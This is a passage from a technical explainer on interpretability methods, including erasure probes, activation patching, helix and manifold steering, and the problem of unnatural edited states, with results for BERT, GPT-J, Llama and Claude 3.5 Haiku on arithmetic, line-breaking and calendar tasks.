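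The danger grows with the number of directions removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. The original method trains one probe after another and removes the directions each one uses. For grammatical relations between words, this took 779 projections, although BERT's hidden states have only 768 coordinates. Mean projection removes just one direction per class, from the average state of all other classes to the average state of that class. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each kind of removal, compared with 94.1% before.

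| Property removed | Repeated probes | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For the first two properties, removing the directions found by repeated probes did less damage than removing random directions, so the drop is not evidence that BERT uses either property. With mean projection, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results. The objection that removing random directions might do as much damage applies much less to the addition test, because it removed only two directions.

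An erasure test can also remove too little. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Even erasing the correct answer from the hidden states hardly affected their accuracy. The models need some information about the answer to get it right, so redundant copies probably survived the erasure. So if erasing a property has little effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

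### Training without the encoder's layers

Maltoni and Ferrara also removed all the encoder's intermediate attention and feed-forward layers and trained the network again. The reduced network took 60 passes through the training data to reach 95% accuracy on addition, compared with 39 for the full network. Multiplication took 426 passes instead of 137. By contrast, a network with no attention layers reached only 0.9% accuracy on addition within 1,000 passes.

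The encoder's layers are therefore unnecessary for addition, which fits their flat profile. But the smaller network learned from scratch and may solve the task differently, so the test can't show whether the original network used its encoder layers. Testing that would require bypassing those layers in the trained network without retraining it.

### Swapping hidden states and predicting the new answer

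Suppose a model is adding 12 and 30, and we replace its hidden state at 12 with the state it would have at 47. If the model stores the operand in that state, its answer should change from 42 to 77. This test, called activation patching, gives stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because many kinds of damage can make a model less accurate but are much less likely to produce a particular new answer.

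The same test works for a proposed shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the hidden state for a number $a$ as a straight line plus four circles:

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right],\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

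Here $C$ is a matrix they fitted to the hidden states, and each circle completes one turn every $T$ numbers. They call the whole shape a helix. They inserted the point the formula gives for 47 instead of the real hidden state for 47, then measured how much the model's score for the new correct answer rose.

They compared the helix with the real state, a polynomial in $a$ with nine terms, and the nine directions in which the states vary most. The table gives the rise in GPT-J's score at the best layer:

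| Task | Real state | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real state, while a smooth curve with the same number of terms achieves 37%. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, so the formula doesn't work just because it is flexible. On the last two tasks, the helix does worse than the nine main directions, so GPT-J must also use other structure in the hidden states for those tasks.

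The four circles still score 6.83 on addition without the straight line. Of these parts, the line would correlate best with value distance, but it adds little to the result. The circle with a period of 100 also carries some information about magnitude, so magnitude may still matter.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the state at the last token fits a helix for $a+b$, and concluded that the models add by rotation, using the Clock algorithm found earlier in small transformers. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because they could not isolate how GPT-J combines the two operands' helices, and the helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other models'.

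### Changing a count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, decides when to break a line in text of fixed width. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six directions capture 95% of the curve's variance.

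Erasing these directions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. This helps check that the effect was selective, since general damage should have affected predictions of other tokens too.

Gurnee and colleagues then edited the character count in the model's hidden state. In one prompt, the last line had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. They subtracted the average hidden state for the current count and added the average for another count. Editing the hidden state along only the six directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

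The model's weights show why the curve is useful. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count until it lines up, slightly offset, with a similar curve for the line width. They then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. If the counts lay on a straight line, a linear step could only stretch or shift them, so the match could not peak at a particular number of remaining characters.

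This is stronger evidence for the geometry than the swap alone. Replacing one count's average state with another's tests whether the model uses those two points as those two counts. The swap could succeed even if the 150 points lay in random order.

### Moving along a line or a circle

A researcher can test the shape between known points by moving a hidden state gradually along the proposed path. In the addition network, one could shift layer 3's states along the probe's direction until the probe's output is one more than the true sum, and do this at every step of the answer. If later layers use the sum as a quantity, 63 + 64 should now give 128 instead of 127, which changes all eight binary digits. If the layer keeps the digits on separate axes of length 1, the same shift moves the highest digit's coordinate by only 0.006, and the answer should stay the same. This test would separate the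 two hypotheses much better than erasure, but Maltoni and Ferrara did not try it.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did something similar with Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 hidden states of questions with the same answer. A smooth curve through the seven averages forms a loop. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, using Hellinger distance. They repeated the procedure for months, letters and ages.

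Wurgaft and colleagues first correlated distances between hidden states with distances along the output curve. They measured the distances between hidden states in a straight line ("straight" in the table) and along the fitted curve ("curve"). The last two columns show how far the outputs strayed from the model's natural outputs when the researchers moved the hidden state from one answer to another in 50 steps. Lower is better in these columns.

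| Task | Correlation, straight | Correlation, curve | Straying, straight | Straying, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The correlations along the curves are less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose the order of the points in advance. Even if they had drawn both curves through randomly scattered points, path length would have depended mostly on the number of steps, and the correlation would still have been close to 1 for a long sequence such as letters or ages.

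The steering results are better evidence. Moving the hidden state along the curve changed the model's answer through the days in order, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days. On an evenly spaced circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only 22% of the radius from the centre, in a region that contains no weekday's hidden states. Part of the curve's advantage comes from how the path was constructed, because it passes through the average hidden states for Wednesday and Thursday.

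Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also searched for hidden states that would move the outputs smoothly along the output curve, without requiring those states to follow the hidden-state curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the hidden-state curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24, so the match is far from complete.

In all these tasks the concept is also the answer, and layer 28 is close to the output, so the results don't show that the same method would work on an intermediate quantity, such as a carry. But curvature matters in at least one other setting. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model whose predictions followed a normal distribution, trying to raise the mean from 300 to 500. Steering in a straight line also made the distribution much wider, while steering along the curve kept its width nearly the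 same.

### When an edited state is unlike any natural one

The main objection to all these tests is that an edit can create a hidden state the model never produces by itself. The output then shows how the model reacts to an unusual state, which may differ from how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) checked three common ways of editing hidden states and found that all three produced states outside the natural distribution.

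They also built a small example in which an edit gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. A network with four input coordinates and three units answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. To change the answer from B to A, the researcher adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Coordinates | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
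|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B edited, first case | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B edited, second case | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Both edits change the answer to A. But the first one works only by activating unit 3, which is inactive on all natural inputs. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count the first edit as a success.

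*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related problem with swapping the component along a single direction. Suppose one coordinate differs between inputs but has no effect on the output, and another could affect the output but is always zero. Swapping the component along the diagonal between them moves both coordinates by half the difference in the first. The second coordinate is then no longer zero and changes the output, so the model appears to store the property along the diagonal. Searching for the direction with the largest effect makes this mistake more likely.

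Comparing the result with that of swapping the whole hidden state can expose the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case from the same research in which swapping one direction lowered the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the entire output of that feed-forward step had an effect of −8%. The comparison isn't decisive, because a direction the researchers considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole-state swap. Wu and colleagues replied that effects through such silent pathways can still be meaningful.

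Grant and colleagues think an unnatural state is harmless when later layers ignore the change and the claim is only about the output. For other cases, they suggest checking whether the edit activates normally silent units, testing it in many contexts, and penalizing edited states that stray from natural ones. In a synthetic task, such a penalty cut the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while swaps still succeeded more than 99% of the time. They caution that smaller deviations make hidden pathways less likely but not impossible.

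The number experiments differ in how much unnatural hidden states could affect their conclusions. When Kantamneni and Tegmark copied the real hidden state for the first operand, they inserted a state the model does produce, since in a decoder that state doesn't depend on the second operand. The only mismatch is that later tokens have already read the old operand in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues added a difference between averages, as in the example with three units, but their account of how attention heads rotate the curve comes from the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on the edit. The erasure test on the addition network has no comparable support, and unnatural edited states could explain its below-chance accuracy.
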